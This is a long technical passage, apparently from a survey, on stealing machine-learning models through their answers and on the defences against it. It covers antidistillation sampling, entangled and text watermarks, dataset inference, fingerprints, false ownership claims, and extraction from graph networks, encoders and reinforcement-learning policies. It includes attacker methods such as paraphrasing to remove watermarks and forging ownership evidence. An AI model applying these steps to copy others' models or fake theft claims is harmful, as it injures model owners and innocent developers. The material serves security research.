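The paper's summary reports a reduction of up to 58.81%, but the largest drop in its measurements is an outlier of 64.81 points, for the boosted data-free attack on pictures of clothing. On CIFAR-10, ActiveThief, which queries with real photos, lost almost nothing. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the theory holds mainly for artificial inputs. Larger weights may also push the victim's probabilities closer to 0 and 1. That would hurt a data-free attack most, since it depends on measuring small changes in the answers.

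An owner can also train the model against a simulated attacker. During training, a second model learns to copy the first from its answers, and the owner adjusts the first so that it stays accurate while the copy performs badly. Answering from an ensemble of several models trained this way makes copying even harder. The owner does not have to guess which inputs are suspicious, but the protection may be weaker if the real attacker trains differently from the simulated one.

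These methods usually require the owner to retrain the victim model. Wang, Wu and Huang (2024), in *Defense against Model Extraction Attack by Bayesian Active Watermarking*, list retraining among the main drawbacks of existing defences and propose light fine-tuning instead. Most owners of a large language model would be unable to repeat its whole training.

### Text that teaches badly

When a language model returns only text, its answers contain no probabilities for the owner to alter, but the owner can still influence which words the model picks. In 2025, Yash Savani and colleagues proposed antidistillation sampling, which favours words that would mislead a student model.

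The owner keeps a small language model as a stand-in for the student and calculates once in which direction its weights would have to move for it to do worse on a set of test problems. A second version of the stand-in, nudged slightly in this direction, is a little worse at the task. If the nudged version gives a token a higher probability than the original does, then training on that token tends to pull a student the same way. The difference serves as a harm score:

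Δ(token) = [log q_nudged(token) − log q(token)] / size of the nudge

The victim model then draws its next token with probabilities proportional to

p(token) · e^(λ · Δ(token))

where p is its own probability and λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose that a model is about to write "so", "therefore" or "thus", and that the harm scores multiplied by λ are 0, 0.5 and 1.5:

| Token | Usual probability | Factor | New probability |
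|---|---|---|---|
| so | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| therefore | 0.30 | 1.65 | 0.32 |
| thus | 0.10 | 4.48 | 0.29 |

A reader would hardly notice one such change, but over thousands of tokens the small effects on a student model's weights add up. In Savani and colleagues' experiments on mathematics problems, students trained on these reasoning traces did much worse than students trained on ordinary ones. The victim model also made more mistakes as λ increased, because it chose more words to which it assigned low probability.

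An attacker could use another language model to paraphrase the traces, which would replace many of the chosen words but keep the reasoning. The attacker could also discard traces that end in a wrong answer, which would remove some of the damage. The method also doesn't protect against a company that uses the victim model only as a grader.

Summarising or rewriting the traces before customers see them removes more information but, as with hard labels, leaves some that is useful. Student models in Allouah and colleagues' tests still learned from summaries. A provider that hides the reasoning completely still has to give customers correct final answers, and an attacker can train on those too.

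Making some answers wrong may not spoil a copy either, since s1 learned well from Gemini traces even though nearly half of their answers were wrong.

### Who gets the worse answers

These defences reduce accuracy for customers who send unfamiliar inputs, though the average loss looks small. In Tang and colleagues' tests, adaptive misinformation lowered the victim models' accuracy by between 0.8 and 1.5 points. At a hospital with an unusual scanner, however, most images might fall below the threshold, and a doctor most needs to know that a prediction is uncertain in those cases. Zhao and colleagues consider the balance between protection and performance particularly difficult in such high-stakes uses.

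Kariyappa and Qureshi acknowledge that their defence is unsuitable for customers who rely on the model's confidence. They also consider an attacker who uses low confidence to spot the false answers, and suggest making those answers look as confident as the true ones. Honest customers then could not spot them either.

Altering answers only for suspected accounts spares most customers, but it depends on how well the provider picks the suspects. With the rates in the previous section, 99 out of 100 flagged customers were innocent. Unlike a blocked customer, who notices and can complain, a customer who unknowingly receives worse answers may use them in a product or a medical decision without the provider ever learning of its mistake. The US agencies' advice to alter answers subtly for suspected distillers carries this risk.

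Withholding detail is safer for these customers, because a hard label or a summary gives them less information without giving them false information. On the bird model, hard labels also protected almost as well as adaptive misinformation, which sends false labels. The best copy made from hard labels reached 53.3%, compared with 52.1% under adaptive misinformation when the attacker did not try to get around it.

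## Proving that a model is a copy

An owner who can't prevent copying can look for evidence of it afterwards by testing whether a rival's model behaves like a copy. Asokan argues that the risk of exposure may deter thieves.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, surveyed 16 methods and found that they all follow roughly the same procedure:

1. The owner prepares secret inputs, together with the answers that the owner's model and any copies should give.
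2. A judge sends these inputs to the suspect model and calculates a score, usually the share of expected answers.
3. The judge compares the score with those of independent models, which other people trained for the same task without using the owner's model.

Suppose that a classifier has ten classes and the owner has 20 secret images, each with a randomly chosen wrong class. An independent model has about a one in ten chance of giving the chosen class, so it should match about 2 of the 20. If the suspect matches 18, the probability of a result at least this high by luck is

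190 · 0.1¹⁸ · 0.9² + 20 · 0.1¹⁹ · 0.9 + 0.1²⁰ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁶

This probability, the p-value, is 0.043 for a suspect that matches 5 of 20, so about one innocent model in 23 would match at least that many.

The calculation assumes a one in ten chance, which may be wrong if the secret images happen to resemble the chosen classes. It is safer to train independent models and measure how often they match. For one common watermark on CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues measured match rates of at most 10% for independent models and at least 48% for models derived from the owner's. A threshold of 29%, halfway between, would separate the two groups. But the derived models started from the owner's weights, and a copy made only through queries can score much lower.

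### Why ordinary watermarks disappear

A watermark is a hidden, testable behaviour that the owner plants in a model. The usual method is backdoor training, in which the owner adds examples with wrong labels to the training data. For instance, the owner might add a small white square to images of the digit 1 and label them "9". A large network can memorise such examples without getting worse at its main task. Researchers have also proposed watermarks for quantum circuits.

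A thief who takes the weight file also takes the watermark, but a copy trained on the model's answers usually lacks it. Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, show why with a very small network. It has two inputs, normally between 0 and 1, and should answer 1 if their sum is greater than 1. The owner also trains it to answer 1 whenever x₂ is −1. Both the victim and the copy answer 1 if their total is positive:

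victim's total = max(0, x₁) + 2 · max(0, x₂) − max(0, x₂ + 2) + 1

copy's total = 0.96 · max(0, x₁) + 1.08 · max(0, x₂) − 1

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Victim's total | Victim's answer | Copy's total | Copy's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.40 | 1 | 0.42 | 1 |
| (0.3, 0.4) | −0.30 | 0 | −0.28 | 0 |
| (0.5, −1), watermark | 0.50 | 1 | −0.52 | 0 |

The attacker sent only ordinary inputs, for which the victim's total is x₁ + x₂ − 1. These answers don't reveal the watermark, so the copy doesn't learn it. Jia and colleagues similarly found that watermarked images activated different units from ordinary digits in a digit classifier.

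### Tying the watermark to the main task

Their remedy, entangled watermarking, makes the network use the same units for both. During training, the program compares how a layer represents the watermarked inputs and real examples of the class that the owner assigned to them. It treats these as two groups and calculates a mixing score:

closeness of two examples = e^(−distance² / T)

r = (total closeness to the example's own group) / (total closeness to both groups)

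S = −(average of log r over all examples)

Here T sets how much small distances count. If the groups form separate clusters, r is close to 1 and S is close to 0. If two groups of equal size mix completely, r is about 0.5 and S about 0.69. The training loss rewards mixing by subtracting the scores of all layers:

loss = usual loss − κ · (S₁ + S₂ + … )

A larger κ makes the watermark more durable but may reduce accuracy. An attacker who learns to recognise real nines now also learns much of the response to the white square.

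Jia and colleagues tested copies trained on the victim's training inputs, labeled with the victim's answers. The table gives the percentage of watermarked inputs that received the planted answer, minus the rate for models without a watermark.

| Data | Ordinary: victim → copy | Entangled: victim → copy | Accuracy cost of entangling (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100.0 → 0.3 | 99.9 → 65.7 | 0.1 |
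| Clothing | 98.8 → 9.0 | 87.8 → 58.1 | 0.2 |
| Clothing, deeper network | 75.6 → 5.7 | 94.2 → 24.6 | 3.3 |
| Spoken words | 98.7 → 3.6 | 96.5 → 41.7 | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.9 → 7.8 | 25.7 → 18.7 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.4 → 8.3 | 67.9 → 21.6 | 0.3 |

On average, 38.4% of the entangled watermark survived in the copies, compared with 5.8% of the ordinary one, and the victim models lost 0.8 points of accuracy. The CIFAR-10 watermark was the weakest, but just under 100 queries were enough to claim ownership with 95% confidence. That is a low standard for an accusation of theft, since the test would wrongly flag one in twenty models that were not copies. The survival rate on CIFAR-10 also varied by about 12 points between runs, so some copies may carry hardly any watermark.

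The entangled watermark is hard to remove by pruning, which deletes units that ordinary inputs rarely activate. On two datasets, pruning a copy until fewer than 20% of the watermarked inputs still triggered the watermark lowered the copy's accuracy by more than 40 points. A copy trained on unrelated photos might inherit less of the watermark, because those photos activate the shared units differently.

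An owner can also put the watermark in the answers instead of the model. DAWN, a method covered in Liu and colleagues' survey, gives each customer wrong answers to a small fraction of queries and records them. A thief who trains on all the answers learns the wrong ones too. However, honest customers also receive wrong answers. The method must also give the same wrong answer to slightly altered versions of an input, or the thief could spot and discard it. Asokan notes that a suitable rule for this is hard to find.

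### Testing for the owner's training data

Dataset inference needs no watermark. Classifiers tend to place their training examples far from the decision boundary, and a copy may inherit some of this even if the attacker never saw the examples. In *Dataset Inference* (2021), Maini, Yaghini and Papernot test for it in four steps, using only hard labels:

1. Start from one of the owner's private training photos and move in a random direction until the suspect's label changes. Record the distance, and repeat for 30 directions.
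2. Do the same with public photos that were not in the training set.
3. Use a small network, trained beforehand on the owner's model, to turn each photo's 30 distances into a score.
4. Test whether the average scores of the private and public photos differ by more than chance would explain.

A single photo provides almost no evidence of whether a model was trained on it, because some photos are easy to classify either way. The average over many photos is much more reliable. Maini and colleagues calculated that, for a simple linear model with 50,000 training examples, guessing whether one example was in the training set is barely more accurate than chance, while the test on the whole set is almost always right.

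These are the p-values when the owner reveals ten private photos:

| Suspect | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's own weights, fine-tuned | 10⁻²⁷ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Copy trained on soft labels | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹ |
| Copy trained on hard labels | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹ |
| Independent model | 0.68 | 1 |

Copies made through queries were harder to identify, especially on CIFAR-100, but revealing fewer than 50 photos was enough in most cases. A test with 100 photos takes up to 30,000 queries, which would cost $30 to $60 at the usual prices. The method also works for models already in use, because the owner doesn't have to retrain them.

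However, Sebastian Szyller and colleagues showed in 2023 that dataset inference can give false alarms when an independent model has learned from very similar data. In Liu and colleagues' measurements, where 100% is the strongest evidence of copying, independent CIFAR-10 models scored up to 90%, while some models derived from the owner's scored only 73%. The two groups also overlapped on the other two datasets, so no threshold could separate them. The test is even less useful for a model trained on public data, since anyone may have used the same examples.

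### Fingerprints

A fingerprint is a set of inputs on which copies agree with the owner's model but independent models do not. Unlike a watermark, it is found after the model is trained and does not reduce its accuracy. To find such inputs, Nils Lukas and colleagues train one group of models on the answers of the owner's model and another on true labels. They then slightly alter ordinary images until the first group assigns them a chosen wrong class and the second does not.

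On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues found that independent models matched at most 28% of these answers, while derived models matched at least 87%. The gap is wider than for the ordinary watermark, but here too the derived models started from the owner's weights. The main drawback is having to train so many models.

### Traces in language models

The owner of a language model can watermark the text it generates. A common method uses a secret key and the last few tokens to pick a "green list", a pseudo-random share γ of the vocabulary, and adds a constant δ to the logits of the tokens on that list. If a model gives "so" a probability of 0.6, "therefore" 0.3 and "thus" 0.1, and only "thus" is green, then δ = 3 raises the probability of "thus" to 0.69. The list changes with the preceding tokens, so the watermark doesn't always favor "thus".

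Someone with the key can count the green tokens. If T is the number of tokens, the count exceeds its expected value by this many standard deviations:

z = (green tokens − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

A model trained on watermarked text picks up a weak preference for the watermark's green tokens. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, call this effect radioactivity. Because the preference is weak, the test needs a lot of text to detect it. If γ, the green share of the vocabulary, is 0.25 and the suspect model picks green tokens 26% of the time, z is only 0.23 for 100 tokens, which could easily be chance. For 225,000 tokens, z is about 11, far too high to be chance.

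The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model on 100,000 instructions and answers written by a newer Llama model, varying the share of watermarked text. If the owner had the suspect model's weights, the p-value fell below 10⁻⁵ when 5% of the training text was watermarked. Through an API that returned only text, reaching that threshold took about 10% watermarked text and roughly 10,000 queries. If the owner had kept the text that the suspect model's developer bought, 1% was enough even through the API.

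The count has to leave out repetitions. Sander and colleagues prompt the suspect model with watermarked text, and an innocent model may repeat some of it. Without a rule that excludes tokens repeated from the prompt and counts each combination of tokens only once, innocent models had average p-values below 10⁻³⁰ in the API test.

Newer watermarks are designed to leave text quality unchanged. *TextSeal*, a watermark from Meta (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), builds on a method that uses the key to give every token a pseudo-random number R between 0 and 1. The method then picks the token with the highest R^(1/p), where p is the token's usual probability. For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and R values of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.7, the results are 0.32, 0.70 and 0.03, so the model picks the second token. Averaged over all keys, each token still appears with its usual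 probability. *TextSeal* alternates between two keys so that the same prompt doesn't always produce the same answer. People noticed no difference in quality in 6,000 comparisons across five languages. Student models still inherited the watermark.

#### Can a thief remove the trace?

Training the student again on human-written text weakens the trace but doesn't erase it. In Sander and colleagues' test, this raised the p-value from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. Discarding wrong or badly formatted answers, as developers usually do before distillation, should not remove the trace either, because the watermark is spread across all the remaining text.

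Paraphrasing works better. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, had another model rewrite the training text before the student learned from it. For one strong watermark, the p-value over 30,000 tokens rose from 10⁻⁷⁸ to 10⁻⁷, which is still convincing evidence of copying. Weaker traces disappeared. Plain paraphrasing also made the student less capable, lowering its score on a conversation benchmark by 15% to 32%.

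Pan and colleagues found that methods aimed at the specific watermark removed the trace in every setting they tested, and one of them hardly affected the student's abilities. They tested small models and only watermarks that depend on the preceding few tokens, but most current schemes work this way. Making the watermark depend on more tokens doesn't solve the problem, because with three preceding tokens the student inherited so little of the watermark that even a million tokens weren't enough to detect it.

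A thief may also weaken a watermark without trying to. When the student learned from several models with different watermark keys, each watermark became harder to detect, and the student performed just as well. This could matter in practice, because US agencies say that most of the Chinese companies they accused in September 2026 used models from more than one American developer.

#### Fingerprints designed for distillation

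Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, adapt antidistillation sampling so that it teaches the student to favour green tokens instead of making it worse at the task. If the small stand-in for the student gives a token the probability q, the method changes the victim's logits as follows:

change to the token's logit = λ · q · (1 − G) if the token is green

change to the token's logit = −λ · q · G if it is not

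G is the total probability of the green tokens, and λ sets the strength. If "therefore" and "thus" are green and the stand-in gives the same probabilities as before, G is 0.4. The changes are −0.24λ for "so", +0.18λ for "therefore" and +0.06λ for "thus". The ordinary watermark would raise both green words equally, even though a student is less likely to learn to write the rarer one.

On school mathematics problems, the new method gave a p-value of 0.01 and the ordinary watermark gave 0.09, while the victim model was equally accurate with both. That is a clear improvement but still weak evidence, and a stronger setting makes the victim less accurate. In a test with mixed training data, the victim solved 52% of the problems with the new method and 47% with the ordinary one. The trace again grew weaker as the share of marked text fell, and neither method worked well when the share was very small.

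Xu and colleagues suggest that a provider might mark only the answers it sends to suspected distillers, but any distiller's account it missed would add unmarked text to the student model's training data.

A provider that never watermarked its text has fewer ways to prove copying. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that existing tests for distillation often depend on watermarks planted in advance. Its own test assumes the owner can write questions relevant to the copied task and, if necessary, compare the suspect model with reference models.

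### False claims of ownership

All these tests assume an honest accuser. Liu and colleagues showed that a dishonest one can "prove" that an independently trained model was stolen. The accuser prepares adversarial examples that fool almost any model trained for the same task, and presents them as a watermark or fingerprint. In the example with 20 secret images, an independent model might then match 19 instead of 2, giving a tiny p-value even though nothing was copied.

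The accuser doesn't need access to the suspect model. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, the accuser's and suspect's models had different architectures and shared no training images. The suspect model still matched 94.3% of the false evidence, well above the ordinary watermark's threshold of 29%. Liu and colleagues also made a false claim against Amazon's face-analysis service, which matched 68.4% of the evidence, above the threshold of 42.4%. Preparing the evidence took less than 20 minutes, excluding the time to train some extra models. *FIT-Print* (2025) reports that three fingerprinting methods had the same weakness and proposes fingerprints with a target fixed in advance.

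A common proposal is to make owners register their evidence with a secure timestamp before any dispute. This stops an accuser from studying a rival's finished model and then inventing evidence that fits it. It doesn't stop the attack above, because the accuser can register adversarial examples before the rival's model exists. Liu and colleagues' false claims succeeded under this rule.

Registration helps more with text watermarks, whose p-values are valid only if the owner chose the key without looking at the suspect. An accuser who tried 100,000 keys after seeing the suspect would expect one to give a p-value below 10⁻⁵ by chance. But even a match with a registered key doesn't prove where the text came from, since *DITTO* (2025) shows that an attacker can imitate another model's watermark.

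Liu and colleagues propose that the judge check the evidence. The judge could train several independent models and reject any claim that would also identify them as copies. This takes computing time, and an accuser who can submit many claims might learn enough about the judge's models to get around the check. The judge could instead create the secret inputs. For a watermark, every owner would have to involve the judge before releasing a model, whereas for a fingerprint, owners would need the judge only in a dispute.

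Innocent developers can also train their models to resist adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10 this reduced the match with false evidence from 94.3% to 32.5%, but it lowered the model's accuracy by about three points and made training take 3 to 30 times as long. The remaining match would still have exceeded the ordinary watermark's threshold of 29%. Developers with rare or private training data may be safer, because the false claims in these experiments relied on data similar to the suspect's.

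## Extraction from graph networks, encoders and reinforcement-learning policies

Most of the attacks described so far copy models that take one image or text and return a class, a score or more text. Attackers can also query other kinds of model, store the answers and train a copy on them, but they have to change part of this process.

| Victim model | Query | Answer | What the attacker has to change |
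|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | a photo | a class or probabilities | |
| Graph network | an item in a network | a class, probabilities or a vector | find or guess the links between items |
| Encoder | a photo | a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers | compare vectors instead of classes |
| Reinforcement-learning policy | a situation | an action | learn whole sequences of actions |

### Graph networks

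A graph is a set of items, called nodes, with links between them. The nodes might be bank customers linked by payments, or scientific papers linked by citations. Each node has attributes, such as a customer's age or the words in a paper. A graph neural network classifies a node from its own attributes and those of its neighbours. Each layer combines a node's numbers with those of its neighbours, so a two-layer network's output for a node depends on everything within two links of it.

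Suppose a fraud detector averages a customer's risk score with those of the customer's neighbours and raises an alarm if the average is above 0.5. A customer with a score of 0.2 and neighbours at 0.9 and 0.7 gets an average of 0.6, which triggers the alarm. An attacker who can't see the links knows only that a score of 0.2 led to an alarm, and a copy trained on that pair learns the wrong rule.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, classified attackers by whether they know the attributes of the nodes they query, the links around them, and a "shadow graph", which is a separate graph of the same kind with its own labels. This gives eight combinations. They left out the one in which the attacker knows nothing and built an attack for each of the other seven. These are some of the fidelities, in per cent, on three citation networks:

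| What the attacker has | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes, ignoring links | 59.0 | 63.2 | 76.1 |
| Attributes and links | 89.6 | 84.8 | 89.0 |
| Attributes, guessing the links | 82.5 | 75.4 | 85.7 |
| Links, no attributes | 80.9 | 60.2 | 72.8 |
| Shadow graph only | 79.0 | 71.4 | 81.8 |
| Shadow graph, attributes and links | 79.0 | 73.6 | 83.7 |

In the second to fourth rows, the attacker queried about a quarter of the nodes (roughly 680 for Cora and 4,900 for Pubmed) and received only hard labels. The attack guesses missing links by adjusting them until a network trained on them classifies the queried nodes well. It replaces missing attributes with an arbitrary identifier for each node, so the copy can't classify nodes from any other graph.

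An attacker with only a shadow graph sends no queries. The copy learns from the shadow graph's own labels, yet it agrees with the victim on 71% to 82% of nodes because both usually label nodes correctly. Adding queries raised fidelity by at most 2.2 points. The victims in the two shadow-graph rows differ from those in the rows above and were trained on only part of each network, so the results aren't strictly comparable. They still suggest that 80% fidelity is weak evidence of successful copying on these graphs.

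#### Graphs the victim has never seen

The networks that Wu and colleagues attacked classify nodes in one fixed graph. In *Model Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks*, Shen, He and colleagues (2021) attacked networks that also work on new graphs. Each query contains a node and its surroundings, taken from the attacker's own graph. The service returns class probabilities, an embedding (a vector of 64 to 256 numbers that summarises the node) or only the node's position on a two-dimensional map for visualisation.

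The attack treats each of the victim's answers as a vector and trains the copy to reproduce that vector. It then adds a small classifier, trained on the nodes' true labels. Shen and colleagues assume that the attacker has these labels, so some of the copy's accuracy may come from the labels rather than from the victim.

The table gives fidelity in per cent, first with known links and then with guessed ones. The victim and the copy were both GraphSAGE networks, a common type of graph network.

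| Graph | Map position | Probabilities | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pubmed | 88.8 → 89.3 | 92.4 → 92.8 | 94.1 → 94.1 |
| DBLP (papers) | 74.8 → 76.1 | 88.4 → 88.2 | 90.4 → 88.6 |
| Coauthor Physics | 84.4 → 80.1 | 97.4 → 97.6 | 97.0 → 96.5 |
| Amazon Photo (products) | 74.1 → 74.3 | 91.6 → 93.1 | 94.1 → 95.4 |

Guessing the links made little difference, probably because the attacker sends the guessed links with the query, so the victim's answer fits the links that the copy trains on. A service with its own fixed graph instead answers from the real links, which the attacker can't see. The guess still has to be good. In a test on Citeseer, the copy's accuracy was 87.9% with optimised links, 73.7% when the attacker linked similar nodes, and 41.1% with random links.

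The attack also worked with few queries. On Pubmed, querying 3% of the nodes (about 590) instead of 27% (about 5,300) lowered the copy's accuracy from 87.0% to 83.9%.

#### Choosing which nodes to query

A provider may block customers who send many queries at once. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CEGA*, therefore start with two random nodes per class and add one node at a time, up to 20 per class. Before each query, their program ranks the remaining nodes by three criteria:

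- centrality, measured by PageRank, which is high for nodes that many important nodes link to
- the copy's uncertainty about the node, measured by the entropy of its current answer
- how much the node differs from those already queried

It queries the node with the best weighted average of its centrality and uncertainty ranks. In the first round, centrality has a weight of 0.64 and uncertainty 0.36, because the copy is still too inaccurate for its uncertainty to be informative. By the tenth round, the weights are 0.23 and 0.77.

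| Graph | Queries | Fidelity, random nodes | Fidelity, CEGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coauthor Physics | 100 | 93.2% | 95.8% |
| Amazon Photo | 160 | 93.3% | 95.3% |
| Amazon Computers | 200 | 88.5% | 90.8% |
| Cora Full (70 classes) | 1,400 | 74.1% | 77.9% |
| DBLP | 100 | 73.9% | 78.5% |

At image-recognition prices, 100 queries would cost 10 to 20 cents. With that many queries, the copy came within two points of one trained on all of the roughly 3,450 available nodes on Coauthor Physics, but the gap was ten points on DBLP. Most of the reduction in queries comes from the graphs themselves, since choosing nodes at random did nearly as well. The attacker also knew the attributes and links of every available node.

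In two papers, Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues reduce the number of queries needed to copy a graph neural network. *Efficient Model-Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (2024) uses contrastive learning, which trains the copy to treat altered versions of the same graph alike, and achieves higher fidelity with fewer queries than an earlier attack. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025) describes how to obtain most of the copy's layers without querying the victim, then use a small query budget on the most informative nodes.

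*GraphIP-Bench* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2026), the broadest comparison so far, tested twelve attacks on ten graphs. With medium budgets, the strongest attacks exceeded 90% fidelity on most graphs, and most attacks took only a few minutes. Copying was harder when linked nodes usually belonged to different classes. On one such graph, built from the text of an encyclopedia article, the best attacks reached 77% fidelity.

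The benchmark contradicts one of the CEGA results. On Amazon Computers, CEGA's fidelity averaged 54% at the largest budget and varied widely between runs. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the high number of links per node. But their victim model classified only 35% of the nodes correctly (measured when it returned only its top class, which doesn't affect accuracy), whereas even Wang and colleagues' copy reached 86%. A badly trained victim may therefore explain part of the difference.

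Researchers have also begun to study graph foundation models, which are large networks pretrained for use on many graphs. *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (2025) notes that earlier attacks targeted only small networks, and *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* (2026) reports that the large ones are vulnerable too.

### Encoders

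An encoder turns an input, such as a photo, into a feature vector, which is a long list of numbers. Owners train encoders without labels, often by contrastive learning, which teaches the encoder to give similar vectors to two altered versions of the same photo and different vectors to different photos. Customers then use the vectors to train small classifiers for their own tasks. A copy is good if classifiers built on it are as accurate as those built on the victim encoder.

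Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *StolenEncoder*, train the copy with this loss:

loss = average of d(victim(x), copy(x)) + 20 · average of d(victim(x), copy(altered x))

Here d is the straight-line distance between two vectors. The second term saves queries. The victim gives nearly the same vector to a photo and an altered version of it, so the attacker can flip the photo or change its colours and reuse the stored vector.

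They tested this on an encoder trained on CIFAR-10, using 2,500 unrelated photos. The last column gives the accuracy of a traffic-sign classifier built on each encoder:

| Encoder | Queries | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | | 80.7% |
| Attacker's own, trained on the same photos without the victim | 0 | 71.4% |
| Copy trained without altered photos | 2,500 | 51.5% |
| Copy, querying every altered photo | 252,500 | 79.1% |
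| Copy, reusing stored answers | 2,500 | 79.2% |

The theft gained about eight points over what the attacker could have achieved honestly with the same photos.

The researchers also copied the image encoder of OpenAI's CLIP, a model that relates images to text. OpenAI trained it on 400 million image–text pairs for 432 hours on 592 chips. Making the copy took 113,000 photos and 54 hours on one chip, and classifiers built on it had at least 93% of the original's accuracy. Copying a commercial encoder from the company Clarifai took 5,000 queries and cost $16, while training and testing four classifiers through Clarifai's service cost $931.60.

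The test tasks were fairly narrow: digits, clothing, house numbers and traffic signs. *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* (Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues, 2022) found larger losses on more varied photos. The victim was an encoder trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photos, and the attack queried it with some of those photos.

| Task | Victim | Copy, 50,000 queries | Copy, 250,000 queries |
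|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 91.9% | 88.5% | 90.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.3% | 65.2% | 80.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.5% | 35.1% | 57.0% |

Even the larger query budget was only about a fifth of the number of training photos. For a smaller encoder trained on 50,000 photos, 9,000 queries were enough to make a copy with 76.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with the victim's 79.0%.

#### Why a vector is worth more than a label

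A label for ten classes carries at most 3.3 bits, while a vector of 2,048 16-bit numbers can carry up to 32,768, though much of that is redundant. Dziedzic and colleagues copied an encoder in two ways, from its vectors and from the labels of a CIFAR-10 classifier built on it. The copy made from vectors reached 75.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 69.6% on house numbers, compared with 66.9% and 38.1% for the copy made from labels. Labels train the copy to separate ten classes, while vectors also contain information useful for other tasks.

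Richer answers helped less with graph networks. In the four GraphSAGE tests above with known links, embeddings beat probabilities by at most 2.5 points and once did slightly worse. Both did much better than map positions on most of the graphs.

#### Why altering the vectors hurts honest customers

A provider can alter a classifier's probabilities and leave the top class correct, which is all that many customers need. An encoder has no top class to preserve, and honest customers train on its vectors just as thieves do. Liu and colleagues tested three ways of altering them. These are the accuracies on traffic signs for the CIFAR-10 encoder:

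| Change to the vectors | Honest customer | Thief |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.7% | 79.4% |
| Keep the 50 largest of 512 numbers, set the rest to zero | 72.6% | 74.5% |
| Round to one decimal | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Poison with small, calculated changes | 70.8% | 56.5% |

The first two changes left the honest customer worse off than the thief, because the customer always has to work with altered vectors, while the thief's finished copy produces complete, unrounded ones.

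Poisoning hurt the thief more than the honest customer, but the customer still lost ten points, and the researchers had let the defender know exactly how the thief would train the copy. The same amount of poisoning on an encoder trained on other photos left the two only 3.5 points apart. Dziedzic and colleagues found a better trade-off with simple random noise, which lowered a copy's performance by up to 10% and an honest customer's by 1% to 2%, though their attacker did nothing to counter the noise. They also explain that targeted poisoning is hard to design for encoders because the provider would have to spoil the training of a copy without spoiling the training of customers' classifiers, whose tasks and labels it doesn't know.

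### Reinforcement-learning policies

A policy controls something, such as a game character or a robot, step by step. It receives a description of the current situation, called the state, and returns an action, which affects the next state. Its owner trains it by reinforcement learning, which rewards good actions. An attacker who watches it run sees the states and the chosen actions, which are equivalent to inputs and hard labels.

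When a copy is trained on these pairs in the usual way, small errors can add up over a long game. If the copy picks a wrong action in 1% of states, it has only a 13% chance of finishing a 200-step game without a mistake. A mistake may also lead it into a state that the victim never reached, where the attacker has no recorded answer, so further mistakes become more likely.

Chen and colleagues, in *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* (2020), treat the theft as imitation learning, which means learning a behaviour from demonstrations. Their attack has two stages:

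1. Train a classifier to recognise, from a policy's actions alone, which family of training algorithms produced it, and apply this classifier to the victim.
2. Train a copy with an algorithm from that family, using the victim's behaviour as the demonstration.

A policy's actions can reveal which algorithm trained it, because some algorithms produce policies that always choose the action with the highest estimated value, while others produce policies that sample actions from learned probabilities.

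In a common form of imitation learning, a second network learns to distinguish the victim's sequences from the copy's, and the copy earns a reward whenever that network misidentifies one of its sequences as the victim's. The copy therefore trains in states that its own errors lead to. This takes no extra queries, but the attacker needs an environment to run the copy in. That is easy to get for a video game, but for a warehouse robot the attacker may have to build a simulator.

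Chen and colleagues report that their copies closely matched the victim models and made adversarial attacks on those models more successful. They could also copy policies that carried watermarks. A 2025 survey by Zhao and colleagues still lists reinforcement learning among the model types that attackers can extract.

The problem of accumulating mistakes now matters more widely because language models that work as agents also act over many steps. On-policy distillation deals with it similarly, by training the student on its own attempts. But the victim model has to score each attempt, so an attacker who uses this method can't rely only on stored answers.

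### Detectors and watermarks on these models

PRADA, the detector that looks for unnatural distances between one customer's images, is poorly suited to all these models. Distances between the attributes of graph nodes don't account for the links between nodes. When Zhao and colleagues applied PRADA to graph networks, the victim's accuracy on Cora fell to 40.2%, compared with 79.6% when the victim returned only its top class. PRADA did not cause such a drop on Citeseer or Pubmed. Adaptive misinformation, which gives false answers to unfamiliar inputs, lowered accuracy on all ten graphs. In an earlier comparison, it lowered the accuracy of image classifiers by only about a point.

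Encoders have no typical query against which a provider could compare new ones, because customers may use them for any kind of photo. A provider could look for customers who send several altered versions of one photo, as Dziedzic and colleagues suggest, but *StolenEncoder* sends each photo only once. Even honest customers can send a policy queries that are suspiciously similar, since each state follows from the last, much like the photos from self-driving cars that set off PRADA's false alarms.

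Graph watermarks weaken in copied models, much as they do with image classifiers. On the Amazon Computers dataset, Zhao and colleagues verified four watermarks perfectly on the victim model, but the share of successful checks on the copies fell to 59%, 15%, 10% and zero.

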